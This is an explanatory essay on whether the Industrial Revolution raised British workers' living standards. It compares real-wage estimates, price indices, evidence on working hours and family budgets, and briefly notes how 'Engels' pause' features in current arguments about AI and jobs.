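# Did the Industrial Revolution Raise Workers' Living Standards? The Evidence, the Dispute and Its Use in Arguments About AI

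## The question and how historians have divided over it

The Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain, was the change between roughly 1760 and 1860 from an economy of farms and hand trades to one of machines, steam power and factories. Whether it made British workers better off is one of the oldest disputes in economic history, though historians agree that workers in 1900 were much better off than workers in 1750. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that the buying power of British wages rose by 123 percent between 1840 and 1900 alone (summarised in Szymon Machajewski, *The Digital Engels' Pause*, 2026).

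Historians disagree about the decades before that. According to the economist Clark Nardinelli, in Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living*, pessimists see no marked improvement until the 1840s or 1850s, while most optimists think living standards were rising by the 1810s or 1820s, or even earlier. Historians also dispute how large the early gains were and how they were distributed. A small average gain can hide heavy losses in particular trades, and workers who lost their trades in 1815 got little benefit from a wage rise in 1845.

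### The events in outline

Cotton was the first industry to mechanize. The chronology here comes from the pessimists' most famous text, *Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), by the German socialist Friedrich Engels. A spinner at a wheel made one thread at a time, and three spinners could not keep one weaver in yarn. In the 1760s James Hargreaves, a Lancashire weaver, built the jenny, a hand-worked frame with sixteen or eighteen spindles. Richard Arkwright designed a spinning machine for mechanical power in the same decade, and Samuel Crompton's mule then combined the two designs. Owners put the machines into mills, which ran on water and, from 1785, on James Watt's steam engine. Weaving remained a hand trade for longer because the power loom could not compete with hand weavers until about 1804. According to Engels, Britain imported under 5 million pounds of raw cotton a year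 in the early 1770s and 528 million in 1841.

Most workers did not work in mills. E. P. Thompson points out in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) that even in the early 1830s Britain had about 213,000 cotton hand-loom weavers, more than all the adults in its cotton, wool and silk mills combined. But the whole country was becoming more crowded. The population of Great Britain grew from 10.5 million in 1801 to 18.1 million in 1841, and that of Leeds grew from 53,000 to 123,000 in thirty years.

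Two other events matter for wages. Britain was at war with France, with short breaks, from 1793 to 1815. A cost-of-living index in Gerard Koot's *The Standard of Living debate and Britain's industrial revolution* (2012) rose by 72.5 percent between about 1790 and the last years of the war, then fell by more than a quarter within roughly a decade. In 1815 Parliament passed the Corn Laws, which held up the price of bread by restricting imports of foreign grain until their repeal in 1846. Thompson writes that troops had to defend the Houses of Parliament from the crowd when the laws went through.

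### Three measures and three questions

A *real wage* is money earnings divided by an index of the prices workers paid. If a labourer's pay rises by a fifth, from 10 shillings a week to 12, while the prices the family pays rise by half, the real wage falls by a fifth.

*Output per worker* is national output, adjusted for inflation, divided by the number of people at work. In an economy of ten workers who make £500 worth of cloth a year, output per worker is £50. If a machine lets the same ten make £750 worth at unchanged prices, output per worker rises by half, to £75.

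The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the rest goes to owners of capital and land. If the ten workers earned £300 between them before the machine and £330 afterwards, the labour share fell from 60 percent to 44 percent.

People who argue about the Industrial Revolution tend to treat three questions as one, and the example of the ten workers helps separate them. The first is whether workers gained in absolute terms. They did, since their average wage rose from £30 to £33 and prices did not change. The second is whether they gained as much as the owners. They gained far less, since the owners' income rose from £200 to £420. The third is whether the workers whose skill the machine replaced shared in the gain. We can't tell from the totals, because all ten workers might have gained £3, or eight might now earn £38 each while the two who were replaced earn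 £13 each.

The evidence that British workers gained in absolute terms over the whole century is fairly secure. Nardinelli cites estimates by the economist N. F. R. Crafts that income per person doubled between 1760 and 1860, from about $400 to $800 in 1970 dollars. The share of all income received by the poorest 65 percent of the population fell from about 29 percent to 25 percent, so their income per person rose by more than 70 percent. This was slower growth than the rest of the population had, and Pete Maw, in *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?*, likewise finds that average income grew much faster than wages. Figures a century apart cannot show whether the people who lost out also shared in the gains, because nobody at work in 1760 was alive in 1860.

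### From Engels to the Cold War

The dispute began soon after the machines were introduced. The poet Robert Southey and the historian Thomas Babington Macaulay had a well-known early debate about it. Koot reports that in the first half of the nineteenth century, few prominent commentators thought machinery had done much for ordinary workers.

Engels came to Manchester in late 1842, aged 22, to learn the cotton trade at his father's firm. He published his book in Germany at 24, and an English translation followed four decades later, as his 1892 preface recalls. He held that weavers before the machines had been materially far better off than their successors, because they chose their own hours, rented a bit of land and usually managed to save. He did not want that world back, since he thought its people were intellectually dead. This comparison is the weakest part of the book. Engels supports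 it with a portrait of village life, not with wages and prices from the period, and he also says that the jenny at first raised weavers' pay, because cheap yarn increased the demand for cloth. His firsthand observations of Manchester in the 1840s do not depend on the comparison. He later granted, in *England in 1845 and 1885*, that the condition of engineers, carpenters and bricklayers, who had strong unions, had "remarkably improved since 1848".

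The gloomy view prevailed among historians into the twentieth century. Arnold Toynbee, who popularised the phrase "industrial revolution" in England, shared it, as did J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whose books on labourers were widely read. In 1926 the economic historian John Clapham attacked what he called the "legend that everything was getting worse for the working man". He argued that after prices fell in 1820–21, wages in general bought definitely more than they had just before the French wars.

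J. L. Hammond found a flaw in Clapham's account of farm workers' wages. Clapham had averaged the county wages without weighting them by the number of labourers in each county. About 60 percent of labourers lived in counties where pay was below his "national average". Clapham accepted the correction, and the Hammonds eventually conceded that earnings had probably risen. Thompson, who recounts the exchange, thought the two sides' economic conclusions had ended up quite close.

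The modern debate begins with T. S. Ashton's *The Standard of Life of the Workers in England, 1790–1830* (1949). Ashton distinguished between what happened to living standards and what the factories did to them, a distinction many later writers have blurred. Factory work might have pushed real wages up while population growth, Irish immigration, war and bad tariffs pushed them down by more. He believed that conditions were improving, at least after 1820, and that the factories had helped. His evidence was thin. He had price tables for Oldham and Manchester but, as Thompson complained, no wage data to compare with them, and by those tables the standard diet of the poor cost hardly less in 1831 than in 1791. Ashton thought, though he called it a guess, that more workers shared in the progress than were shut out of it.

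Five years later Ashton stated his guess with more confidence. His essay reappeared in *Capitalism and the Historians* (1954), by Friedrich Hayek, Ashton and colleagues. The book's contributors held that workers lived better under capitalism than before it, despite the long hours. In a new chapter, Ashton wrote that historians now generally agreed that the majority had made a "substantial" gain in real wages. Thompson could find no further evidence for the change and blamed the influence of Ashton's associates. Hayek had drawn the contributors from a group that met to discuss how to preserve a free society against totalitarianism.

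The debate was heated largely because of the Cold War. Britain had industrialised under private ownership and the Soviet Union under state planning, while much of Asia and Africa had yet to industrialise, so the fate of Lancashire weavers seemed to be evidence about which system to choose. Pessimists, according to an earlier edition of Nardinelli's article, wanted to show that industrialisation under capitalism necessarily hurt working people, while optimists defended capitalism by showing that everyone had gained.

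The best-known exchange of those years was between Eric Hobsbawm, a Marxist, and Max Hartwell, an optimist. Hobsbawm thought the wage evidence inconclusive and looked instead at what people ate. He argued that the number of cattle and sheep slaughtered at various markets had not kept up with population before 1840, which suggested that people were eating less meat per head. He also pointed to high unemployment. Hartwell replied that new markets had opened, so counts at the old ones missed part of the trade, and that cheap cotton clothing, popular periodicals and imported fruit had become affordable after 1820. His main argument was theoretical. Output per worker and average income were rising, so living standards could have fallen only if unemployment or inequality had increased implausibly.

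That argument is persuasive over a century but much less so over the fifty years in dispute. Nardinelli calculates that if income per person grew by only 0.3 percent a year between 1790 and 1840, it rose by about 16 percent in all, and the poorer 65 percent would have gained nothing if their share of income had fallen to 86 percent of its starting level. Nardinelli reports a fall of that size, from 29 percent to 25, between 1760 and 1860. If all of it came between 1790 and 1840, the incomes of the poorer two-thirds would have stagnated without any implausible jump in inequality. Only data on wages and incomes can settle whether that happened.

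### Thompson's objection and the turn to statistics

Hobsbawm had argued in his opponents' quantitative terms. Gareth Stedman Jones, reviewing Hobsbawm's *Labouring Men*, saw a danger in Marxist historians doing this. Thompson declined to do it. Some of the most bitter conflicts of the period, he wrote, "turned on issues which are not encompassed by cost-of-living series". The potters of the early 1830s fought the truck system, under which employers paid in goods instead of money, and textile workers campaigned for a ten-hour day. Miners in the north-east struck in 1831 over security of employment, company shops and child labour. Workers in many trades demanded the right to join a union.

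Thompson accepted that average material standards had improved slightly between 1790 and 1840, but held that exploitation, insecurity and misery had increased over the same years. His example of coal miners shows how both could be true. Their real wages rose, but they worked longer and harder for them, and many were worn out before they were forty, so their families might have felt ruined despite the higher wages.

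No wage series can refute an objection of this kind, because it concerns what wages leave out. But the objection does not help to determine how far wages rose, and Thompson had no measure of misery to compare with the measures he criticised. He relied on testimony, such as an address that a cotton spinner published during a Manchester strike in 1818, which he admitted was one side's case. He also made a technical point that applies to every later estimate, which is that the answer depends on the dates compared. Comparing 1780 with 1830 favours the pessimists, and comparing 1800 with 1850 favours the optimists.

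From the 1980s the argument moved to statistics. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated that manual workers' real wages doubled between 1819 and 1851. In 1988 Joel Mokyr inferred living standards from what people consumed and concluded that the data were consistent with little or no improvement between 1790 and 1850. A decade later Charles Feinstein used a new price index and estimated that real wages rose by less than 30 percent from about 1780 to the mid-1850s.

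Feinstein's view has largely prevailed, but some historians object to it. In *Diets, Hunger and Living Standards During the British Industrial Revolution* (2018), Emma Griffin complains that only economic historians now study the subject, and that they keep concluding that real wages stagnated while everything else got worse. Griffin thinks the evidence is more mixed and that national averages hide differences between town and country, men and women, and adults and children.

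### Why the question has come back

Debate about artificial intelligence has drawn new attention to the subject. People often invoke "Engels' pause", a phrase Allen coined in 2009 for the decades when, by his estimates, output per worker grew far faster than real wages (46 percent against 12 percent between 1780 and 1840). East Money's *AI时代别让“恩格斯停顿”重演* (2026; "Don't let Engels' pause happen again in the AI era") reports on a seminar about the idea held in China that October. In Northern Ireland, Slugger O'Toole's *Artificial Intelligence and the Engels’ Pause* (2026) discusses the same history alongside Elon Musk's forecast of "incredible abundance". Others find history reassuring, including Rikki Schlott, whose *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, treats it as a reminder that technology makes lives better. Schlott and Allen could both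 be right, since wages can lag for fifty or sixty years and lives still improve in the long run. But sixty years is longer than a working life, and many people died before the pause ended.

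## How real wages are estimated and why the estimates differ

The 12 percent rise in real wages behind "Engels' pause" is the lowest of four estimates that *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) reports for the period from 1780 to 1840. The others are 18, 35 and 46.5 percent. Much of the disagreement comes from how historians combine the surviving records of pay and prices, and some choices that look minor noticeably affect the result.

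### From account books to a real wage

No office collected national wage statistics in 1780, so historians begin with the account books of estates, parishes, charities and firms. Estimating pay for even one occupation can require adjustments. In *Average Earnings and Retail Prices, UK, 1209-2010*, Gregory Clark (2011) adds 8.6 percent to farm labourers' ordinary day wage because they earned 61 percent more during six weeks of harvest and 32 percent more during two weeks of haymaking.

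Each occupation's wage must then be weighted by the number of people who worked in it. For the years before the 1841 census, the best evidence for men comes from marriage registers of 1813 to 1820, which give the occupation of the groom's father. The registers describe 28 percent of these fathers only as "labourer". The historians who compiled the figures assigned 78 percent of these labourers to farms, because roughly that share of labourers worked on farms in 1851. At the pay levels Clark gives for 1866, assigning all of them to farms would lower the average male wage by about 3 percent.

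The remaining steps are to allow for unemployment, price what workers bought, and divide earnings by prices. An example with invented numbers shows how much job weights and unemployment can change the estimate of earnings. In the first year, sixty of a town's hundred workers are farm labourers on 8 shillings a week and forty are builders on 12, so the average is 9.6 shillings. A generation later, labourers get 10 shillings, builders get 18, and ten of the labourers have become builders. The average is now 14 shillings, up 46 percent. With the old weights of sixty and forty it would be 13.2 shillings, up 37.5 percent, because the move into better-paid work would not count as a gain. If everyone had work in the first year but one in ten workers in each job has none in the second, average earnings across all hundred rise to only 12.6 shillings, up 31 percent.

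Meanwhile bread has become 50 percent dearer and cloth 40 percent cheaper. If families spent three quarters of their money on bread and a quarter on cloth, their cost of living rose by 27.5 percent:

0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 1.275

The real wage rose by only 3 percent (1.3125 ÷ 1.275). If families instead spent equal amounts on the two goods, the cost of living rose by 5 percent and the real wage by 25 percent. Wages and prices are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the weight given to food.

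That sum assumes that families buy the same basket in both years, when in fact people buy less of what gets dearer. Clark uses a formula that allows for this. It raises the price change of each good to the power of that good's share in spending, and multiplies the results:

P = P₁^b₁ × P₂^b₂ × … , where the shares b add up to 1

This assumes that families keep spending the same share of their money on each good, so they buy less bread and more cloth. With three quarters of spending on bread, the cost of living in the invented town rises by 19 percent instead of 27.5 percent, and the real wage rises by 10 percent instead of 3 percent.

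The share of a family's spending that goes to each good changes over a long period. Horrell (2023), in *Household consumption and the consumer price index, England, 1260-1869*, reconstructed the budget of a labouring family of five at eight dates, using sources that include the values courts put on stolen clothes. Horrell used each budget to weight prices in the surrounding years, then linked these periods into one index. For most of the six centuries, this index hardly differs from those with a fixed basket, because nearly everything a family bought came from English farms and prices moved together. The indices diverge only from the later eighteenth century, when sugar, other imports and manufactured goods meant that prices no longer moved together. The choice of index therefore starts to matter in the decades that optimists and pessimists dispute.

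### Lindert and Williamson, and Feinstein's revision

Lindert and Williamson estimated in 1983 that manual workers' real wages doubled between 1819 and 1851. They collected men's full-time pay in a range of occupations and weighted each occupation by its size. They also built a new price index that included rent, a large expense for families in towns. But their rent data came from a few dozen cottages at Trentham in Staffordshire, which are weak evidence of what families paid in Leeds or London. In 1985 Crafts also argued that they had overstated the fall in clothing prices.

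The dates compared also matter, as Thompson warned. A comparison that begins in 1819 includes all of the price fall of 1820–21, which favours the optimists.

Charles Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) re-estimated both money earnings and the cost of living. Feinstein's earnings estimates cover male and female manual workers in Britain from 1770 onwards, across many industries, including cotton and shipbuilding. Crafts notes that these are earnings, not wage rates. A wage rate is what a day's work pays, while earnings also reflect piecework, overtime and short weeks. For rent, Feinstein used the assessed value of property across the country instead of in one village. Most of the difference from Lindert and Williamson's estimates came from the new price index, in which the cost of living fell much less after the French wars than it did in theirs.

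On this measure, real earnings rose 12 percent by 1840 and less than 30 percent by the mid-1850s, so more than half of the gain came in the last fifteen years or so. Feinstein thought this still did not show how well a family lived, so he made three further adjustments. He adjusted for unemployment, which nobody had counted nationally at the time, and for dependants, because the population was growing fast and each earner had more people to support. He also adjusted for the cost of living in towns, where rents were higher and conditions worse, because part of the higher pay there only compensated people for moving.

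After these adjustments, the standard of living of the average working-class family rose by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s. If the rise was exactly 30 percent before the adjustments and 15 percent after them, together they lowered the 1850s level by about 12 percent. They are the least certain part of the estimate, particularly the allowance for town life, which requires putting a money value on bad air and crowding. But all three lower the estimate, and leaving them out would mean assuming they were zero.

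### Clark's case for larger gains

Clark is much more optimistic. Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, used the wages of building workers over eight centuries and found that real wages had no trend before 1800. Clark's later *The Macroeconomic Aggregates for England, 1209-2008* uses broader wage data and goes further, finding that real wages grew faster than output per person during the Industrial Revolution and that unskilled workers gained the most.

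Clark's best argument concerns farm workers, still the largest single group of workers in the early nineteenth century. Feinstein had relied on a series that the statistician Arthur Bowley published in 1898. Clark built a new series from the records, and the two "diverge wildly" between 1795 and 1815. Feinstein had misgivings about Bowley's figures, and had written of "the absence of a reliable benchmark between 1795 and 1824". In those years Bowley's index rises by 56 percent and then drops sharply, and both movements depend on interpolation from very little information.

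The correction makes only a modest difference over the whole period. Clark's average wage rises 9 percent more than Feinstein's between the 1770s and the 1860s. After 1820 the two series move almost together, and either would predict 92 percent of the variation in the other. But they give quite different estimates of wage growth when measured from 1800 or 1810.

Clark's average is limited because it covers few occupations. It combines the wages of farm workers, coal miners and builders, and uses builders' wages to represent everyone outside farming, fishing and coal. Clark therefore counts hand-loom weavers and cotton spinners as if their wages grew at the same rate as builders' wages. Clark defends the average by pointing out that after 1820 it agrees closely with Feinstein's, which covers a much wider range of trades. This is a fair defence of the average, but it doesn't show how weavers'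 own wages changed.

Clark also holds several quantities constant because better evidence is lacking. Clark assumes that women, boys and girls had the same share of the workforce and the same relative pay as in 1866, and that everyone worked 300 days a year, which Clark calls "a contentious choice". Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, similarly adds a constant 14 percent to manual earnings to cover salaried and self-employed people. A constant mark-up does not affect estimated growth, but if the true proportion was changing, the estimate will be wrong by the amount of the change.

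Clark's most interesting change to the price data concerns bread. Many London bread prices survive, but until 1815 a statute set how much flour a baker should get from a bushel of wheat and how many loaves from that flour. Clark believes this regulation changed the quality of the loaf over time, so that the recorded prices are not for a constant good. Clark instead estimates what a loaf should have cost from the prices of wheat, skilled labour, salt, firewood and candles. This removes the problem of quality but assumes that the relation between these prices and the cost of a loaf never changed.

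Differences in quality also make the prices of other goods hard to compare. In London in 1827, the Clothworkers' Guild paid 20 pence for a gallon of milk, the Bethlem asylum paid 13 and the King's Household paid 24. If the surviving accounts for one decade came mostly from asylums and those for the next mostly from palaces, milk would seem to have nearly doubled in price. Clark corrects for this by estimating the typical price gap between types of product and buyer and removing it before comparing years.

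Estimates also differ because price indices are weighted by different groups' spending. Clark's 2011 index covers all earners, including the middle classes, and so gives some weight to servants. Wheat bread has a minimum weight of 9 percent in that index and 13 percent in Clark's separate index for workers. At those weights, a doubling of the price of bread raises the general index by about 6 percent and the workers' index by about 9 percent. The workers' index is the right one for a dispute about labourers' living standards.

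### Allen's reply

*Pessimism preserved* (Allen, 2007) examines the weights and component series in Feinstein's and Clark's price indexes. Allen thought some of Clark's innovations improved the index but many of the others "degrade" it. He made a new index from the best parts of both, and it was much closer to Feinstein's than to Clark's.

Allen used Feinstein's figures for money earnings, so the whole difference between their estimates of real earnings growth, 18 percent for Allen and 12 percent for Feinstein, must come from prices. Allen's cost of living, measured relative to 1780, is about 5 percent lower than Feinstein's by 1840 because he adopted parts of Clark's price index. Those parts therefore raise the estimate of workers' real earnings by about 5 percent.

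The gap between Feinstein's and Clark's estimates is much larger. If both series are set equal in 1780, Clark's real earnings are 31 percent higher than Feinstein's by 1840. Faster growth in Clark's money wages accounts for perhaps 9 percent, if the difference in growth from the 1770s to the 1860s is a fair guide to these sixty years. That leaves about 20 percent for prices. This rough comparison suggests that about two thirds of the disagreement is about prices and the rest is about money wages.

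Clark's and Feinstein's series for house rents show virtually the same increase between 1770 and 1860, but Clark's is much higher around 1800. Clark uses Charity Commission records of the rents charities received when they let property anew. Allen objects that rents on new lettings rise faster than the average during inflation, because sitting tenants go on paying the old rent. Feinstein used assessed values, which cover both old and new lettings. Clark's higher rents make workers look poorer in 1800, and so make their gains over the next half century look larger. The choice of rent series therefore explains a good deal of the gap between estimates of real wage growth that start in 1800, but little of the gap between those that run from 1770 to 1860.

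Allen also shows, against Clark, that even with Clark's price index, real wages still pause during the Industrial Revolution and income still shifts away from labour, though by less. In the series Allen prefers, the real wage grew by 0.39 percent a year from 1760 to 1800, did not grow from 1800 to 1830, and then grew by 0.86 percent a year until 1860.

The remaining estimate in Crafts's list, 35 percent, comes from *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf 2019). Unlike the others, it is based on payments to workers hired by the year, which avoids having to guess how many days a day-labourer worked.

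| Series | What sets it apart | Rise in real earnings, 1780–1840 | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | Earnings in many industries; new price index | 12% | 0.19% |
| Allen | Feinstein's earnings; price index from the best parts of Feinstein's and Clark's | 18% | 0.28% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | Pay of workers hired by the year | 35% | 0.50% |
| Clark | Farm, coal and building wages; Clark's own price index | 46.5% | 0.64% |

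Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the wage data of Clark or of Humphries and Weisdorf to Feinstein's, but does not argue the point at length. This judgment seems too quick for the farm wages of 1795 to 1815, since Feinstein himself had doubts about them. The pessimists have the stronger case on prices, because Allen tested the two indices component by component and Clark's held up less well. However, Allen was not a neutral judge, and Horrell's work gives some reason to suspect that fixed baskets overstate the rise in living costs when prices are climbing. A gain of between 12 and 25 percent seems more likely than one of 45 percent. Even Clark's figure of 0.64 percent a year is slow by later standards, and at that rate real earnings would take more than a century to double.

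### The contractors' bills

Many long wage series for England depend on records of building work, because cathedrals, colleges and hospitals needed regular repairs and kept the bills. In 2018 the economic historian Judy Stephenson pointed out that historians had mistaken contractors' charges for workers' wages in the London series. Large institutions there usually paid contractors instead of hiring masons and labourers directly. The contractors charged a daily rate for each man, paid him less, and kept the difference to cover their costs and profit. Stephenson estimated that actual pay before 1800 was some 20 to 30 percent lower than the rates historians had used.

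Allen defended the older figures in print in 2019, and Stephenson replied. They disagreed mainly about why Britain industrialised first. Allen holds that British labour was expensive relative to machinery, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing. He argues, for example, that the wage of hand-loom weavers relative to the cost of machinery drove the perfection of the power loom. This explanation depends on the level of British wages compared with wages elsewhere, so cutting the estimates of London pay by a quarter would weaken it unless the estimates of foreign wages needed the same correction.

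The contractors' cut distorts estimates of wage growth only if it changed over time. If contractors kept a quarter of the bill in both 1780 and 1840, the men's pay rose as fast as the bills did. If their cut shrank from a quarter to a tenth, pay rose 20 percent relative to the bills, and if it widened, pay rose more slowly than the bills. The evidence stops in 1800, so it can't show which of these happened. The problem matters most for Clark's estimates, to the extent that his building wages come from bills of this sort, because he uses those wages to represent most of the economy outside farming. It matters less for Feinstein's index, which includes building as only one of many trades.

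### Mokyr's test from tea and sugar

Because real-wage estimates depend so much on weights and missing records, evidence that doesn't use wages would help. In a 1988 study, Mokyr tried to provide it by looking at consumption of tea, sugar and tobacco. These goods were imported and taxed, so customs officers recorded the quantities with some care. They were also small luxuries that working families bought more of when they could afford to, so if real incomes had risen much, consumption per head should have risen too.

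Prices complicate this, because people also buy more sugar when it gets cheaper. Mokyr therefore used estimates of how strongly consumption responds to income and to price to work out what income would explain the amount people bought. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a 10 percent rise in income raises sugar consumption by 10 percent, and a 10 percent fall in price raises it by 5 percent. If the price falls by 20 percent, consumption should rise by about 10 percent. If people buy no more sugar, their incomes must have fallen by about 10 percent.

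Consumption per head of these goods barely rose before the mid-1840s, which led Mokyr to his pessimistic conclusion. But customs records omit smuggled goods, and the method relies on an estimate of how consumption responds to income and price. Families may also have spent their gains on other things, such as the cheap cotton clothing that Hartwell had pointed to.

Mokyr's test also measures consumption per head of the population, children included, while Feinstein, Allen and Clark estimated earnings per worker. In a population with a growing share of children, a worker's pay could buy 10 or 15 percent more while each member of the family drank no more tea than before. Mokyr's result is therefore compatible with Feinstein's estimated gain of 12 percent and probably with Allen's 18 percent. It is much harder to reconcile with Clark's 46.5 percent, because a gain of that size should have increased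 each person's sugar consumption even in a large family.

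## How many hours and how many earners stood behind a family's income

To estimate a man's yearly income from his day wage, historians need the number of days he worked, which few account books record. Most historians have assumed 250 days, or a five-day week with two weeks' holiday. If the working year lengthened from 250 days to 320, a man paid a shilling a day would have gone from earning £12 10s a year to £16, and an estimate that assumes 250 days throughout would miss this 28 percent rise.

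A family's yearly income depended on who earned besides the man, and what it could buy for each person depended on how many shared it. Horrell, Humphries and Weisdorf (2022), in *Beyond the male breadwinner*, complain that most studies assume that the husband always had full-time work and was the only earner.

### Men hired by the year

In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf base their yearly wage figures on 6,800 payments to unskilled men, including farm servants, footmen, coachmen and herdsmen. These men usually got board and lodging as well as cash, but the accounts record only the cash. To account for the board, Humphries and Weisdorf add the cost of Allen's "respectability basket", a year's supply for one adult that includes 234 kilograms of bread, 26 kilograms of meat and 182 litres of beer, along with fuel, linen, candles and a small allowance for rent.

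The next step, which Humphries and Weisdorf take from Gregory Clark and Ysbrand van der Werf, relies on competition. If day labour brought in more over a year than service did, servants would leave for day labour. If it brought in less, labourers would look for places as servants. Employers compared costs too. Robert Loder, a methodical early modern farmer, worked out what his servants cost to keep and decided that it was best to have as few as possible. Servants and day labourers should therefore have earned about the same in a year, which gives the number of days the labourer worked:

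days worked in a year = yearly pay ÷ day wage

In the 1760s a man hired by the year got 1,664 pence in cash and board worth 1,303 pence, or 2,967 pence in all. A farm labourer paid 11.55 pence a day had to work 257 days to earn as much. The same calculation for the 1830s gives 338 days.

| Decade | Yearly pay, with board (pence) | Day wage (pence) | Implied days of work | Baskets the yearly pay could buy |
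|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1650s | 2,038 | 9.86 | 207 | 1.75 |
| 1760s | 2,967 | 11.55 | 257 | 2.27 |
| 1780s | 4,054 | 13.29 | 305 | 2.89 |
| 1800s | 6,408 | 20.02 | 320 | 2.86 |
| 1830s | 6,903 | 20.43 | 338 | 3.79 |

Humphries and Weisdorf conclude that the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. They also conclude that unskilled men's incomes began their long rise in the late sixteenth century, more than two hundred years earlier than estimates from day wages suggest.

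Between the 1760s and the 1830s, real yearly income rose by 67 percent. Real daily pay rose by only 27 percent, and the rest of the gain came from working 31.5 percent more days (1.27 × 1.315 = 1.67).

The figure of 338 days is hard to believe, since a year has only about 313 days that are not Sundays. It is probably too high partly because the day wages used to calculate it exclude harvest work, which paid more. Raising those wages by the 8.6 percent that Clark allows for harvest and haymaking lowers 338 days to 311 and 257 days to 237, but the percentage growth between the two dates stays the same.

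The estimate of growth has weaknesses too. More than half of the increase in days worked comes between the 1760s and the 1770s, when cash pay for men hired by the year rose by 39 percent while day wages rose by 7 percent. A jump that large may reflect a change in which accounts survive. Humphries and Weisdorf have only 223 payments for the half-century after 1800.

These weaknesses lend some support to Crafts's preference for Feinstein's wage data. So do the use of an estimated value for board and the decline of yearly hiring. By 1871 only 16 percent of hired farm workers were servants on yearly terms, and they may not have been typical.

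### What witnesses told the courts

Another estimate, from an unrelated source, gives a very similar rise. *The Longest Years* (Voth 2001) uses records of criminal cases from the Old Bailey in London and the assize courts of northern England. Witnesses normally told the court when they had seen the alleged crime and what they were doing at the time. Voth treats them like people in modern studies who note what they are doing whenever a beeper sounds. If people witnessed crimes at random moments, the share of witnesses who were at work would equal the share of waking time people spent working. Because crimes are more common at some hours than at others, Voth gives extra weight to witnesses from hours with few reports.

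Around 1760, 41.5 percent of the male witnesses were at work. With about seventeen waking hours a day, that comes to 2,576 hours of work a year. The estimates for 1800 and 1830 are 3,328 and 3,356 hours.

Working hours rose by a total of 780 between 1760 and 1830, which is 30 percent of the 1760 level. Voth calls 23 percent the most likely figure, but 780 hours is 23 percent of the 1830 level. Voth's growth rate of 0.38 percent a year also gives a rise of 30 percent over the seventy years.

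The margin of error is wide, mainly because the 1830 sample has only 194 witnesses, 28 of them from the north. The true rise could be anywhere from 138 to 1,422 hours. The rise between 1760 and 1800 is better established, at 356 to 1,148 hours. The courts also covered areas where only 29 percent of England's men lived. Voth notes that some historians think workers around Birmingham kept up "St Monday", the custom of taking Monday off, until after 1850.

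Even so, Voth's 30 percent rise in hours is close to the 32 percent rise in days that Humphries and Weisdorf's figures imply. Dividing Voth's hours by their days gives a working day of about ten hours in both the 1760s and the 1830s, which suggests that people worked more days rather than longer ones. Both estimates are rough, but there is little reason to expect farm accounts and court records to be wrong in the same direction.

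In Voth's breakdown, the extra hours seem to have come from farming and from trade and services, not from factories. Men in manufacturing already worked about 3,600 hours a year around 1760, and slightly fewer in 1830. This breakdown is the weakest part of the study, since the earliest sample has only nineteen farm workers.

### What longer hours do to a gain in income

Suppose a man's yearly income buys 30 percent more than his father's did, but he works 30 percent more hours. An hour of his work buys the same amount as an hour of his father's did. He is better off only if the extra goods are worth more to him than the free time he gave up.

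Consumption per head grew by 0.38 percent a year between 1760 and 1831, or about 31 percent in all. Voth adjusted this figure for the leisure people lost by working longer hours, valuing each lost hour at the average consumption that an hour of work paid for. After this adjustment, growth falls to 0.04 or 0.05 percent a year, or 3 or 4 percent over the whole period.

That value is probably too high for some of the lost hours. It suits a man who could have found more work but preferred to rest. A labourer who was idle in January because no farmer would hire him might have given up the time for less, and for him the extra work was mostly a gain. But an already exhausted man may have valued his last hours of rest at more than his pay. The true gain probably lies between Voth's 4 percent and the unadjusted 31 percent.

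Humphries and Weisdorf themselves say that workers probably had to work more of the year for any gains, and optimists who rely on the pair's estimates of yearly income have to accept this as well.

### Wives and children

A couple with three young children needed 3.5 of Allen's baskets a year, counting each child as half an adult. In the 1760s an unskilled man's yearly income bought 2.27, enough for himself, his wife and about half of one child's needs. On Humphries and Weisdorf's figures, his income did not buy 3.5 baskets until the 1820s. *Family standards of living over the long run, England 1280-1850* (Weisdorf, Humphries and Horrell, 2021) likewise finds that a man's work alone could rarely keep a family at a respectable level.

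Sara Horrell and Jane Humphries studied surviving household budgets from 1750 to 1850. Horrell and colleagues report that 35 percent of the wives in these budgets worked regularly, 25 percent worked now and then, and the rest had no paid work. Two women on a farm near Sheffield worked 112 and 124 days in a year. From evidence like this, Horrell and colleagues assume that a wife worked one day a week while her children were young and two days a week later on.

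Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that men earned at least twice as much as women around 1800, so a wife who worked one day a week added at most about a tenth to her husband's income.

Horrell and colleagues conclude that about a third of working families lacked a reliable male earner. In the working-class autobiographies that Humphries used to study child labour, about 16 percent of the writers had lost their fathers in childhood. In a similar share of families, the father had left, or lived at home but did not support the family adequately. People who wrote autobiographies were not typical workers, but a simulation from population records also finds that 16 percent of working-class children lost their fathers before fourteen. No such check exists for the fathers who left or failed to provide.

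Horrell, Humphries and Voth (1998), in *Stature and relative deprivation*, found that fatherless families were poor because women earned so little, and that poor relief replaced only part of the lost income. Children from these families were overrepresented among child workers in mines and factories, and they started young, in jobs with long hours.

### The family over a lifetime

A family's needs change as children are born and grow up, so comparing income and needs at one point in time can mislead. Horrell and colleagues therefore model couples from age 15 to 75. Both partners work full-time until they marry at 25, and then the wife works less. Children can work from age 6 and leave home at 15. Couples can save but can't borrow. If income and savings fall short of the respectability basket, the model calculates how many days the children would have to work to fill the gap.

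One real family in the data shows how much a household's needs could change. Hannah Simes married John North in Odiham, Hampshire, in 1804, and they had seven children, one of whom died in infancy. The household needed two baskets a year when they married, 3.8 after ten years and 5.4 at the peak. In the 1810s an unskilled man's yearly income bought 2.9 baskets.

From about 1700, an average-sized family with two healthy parents could live respectably without sending its children to work, provided the couple had saved before they married. Until about 1830, the largest families needed each child to work up to 60 days a year to live this way, even when the father had steady work.

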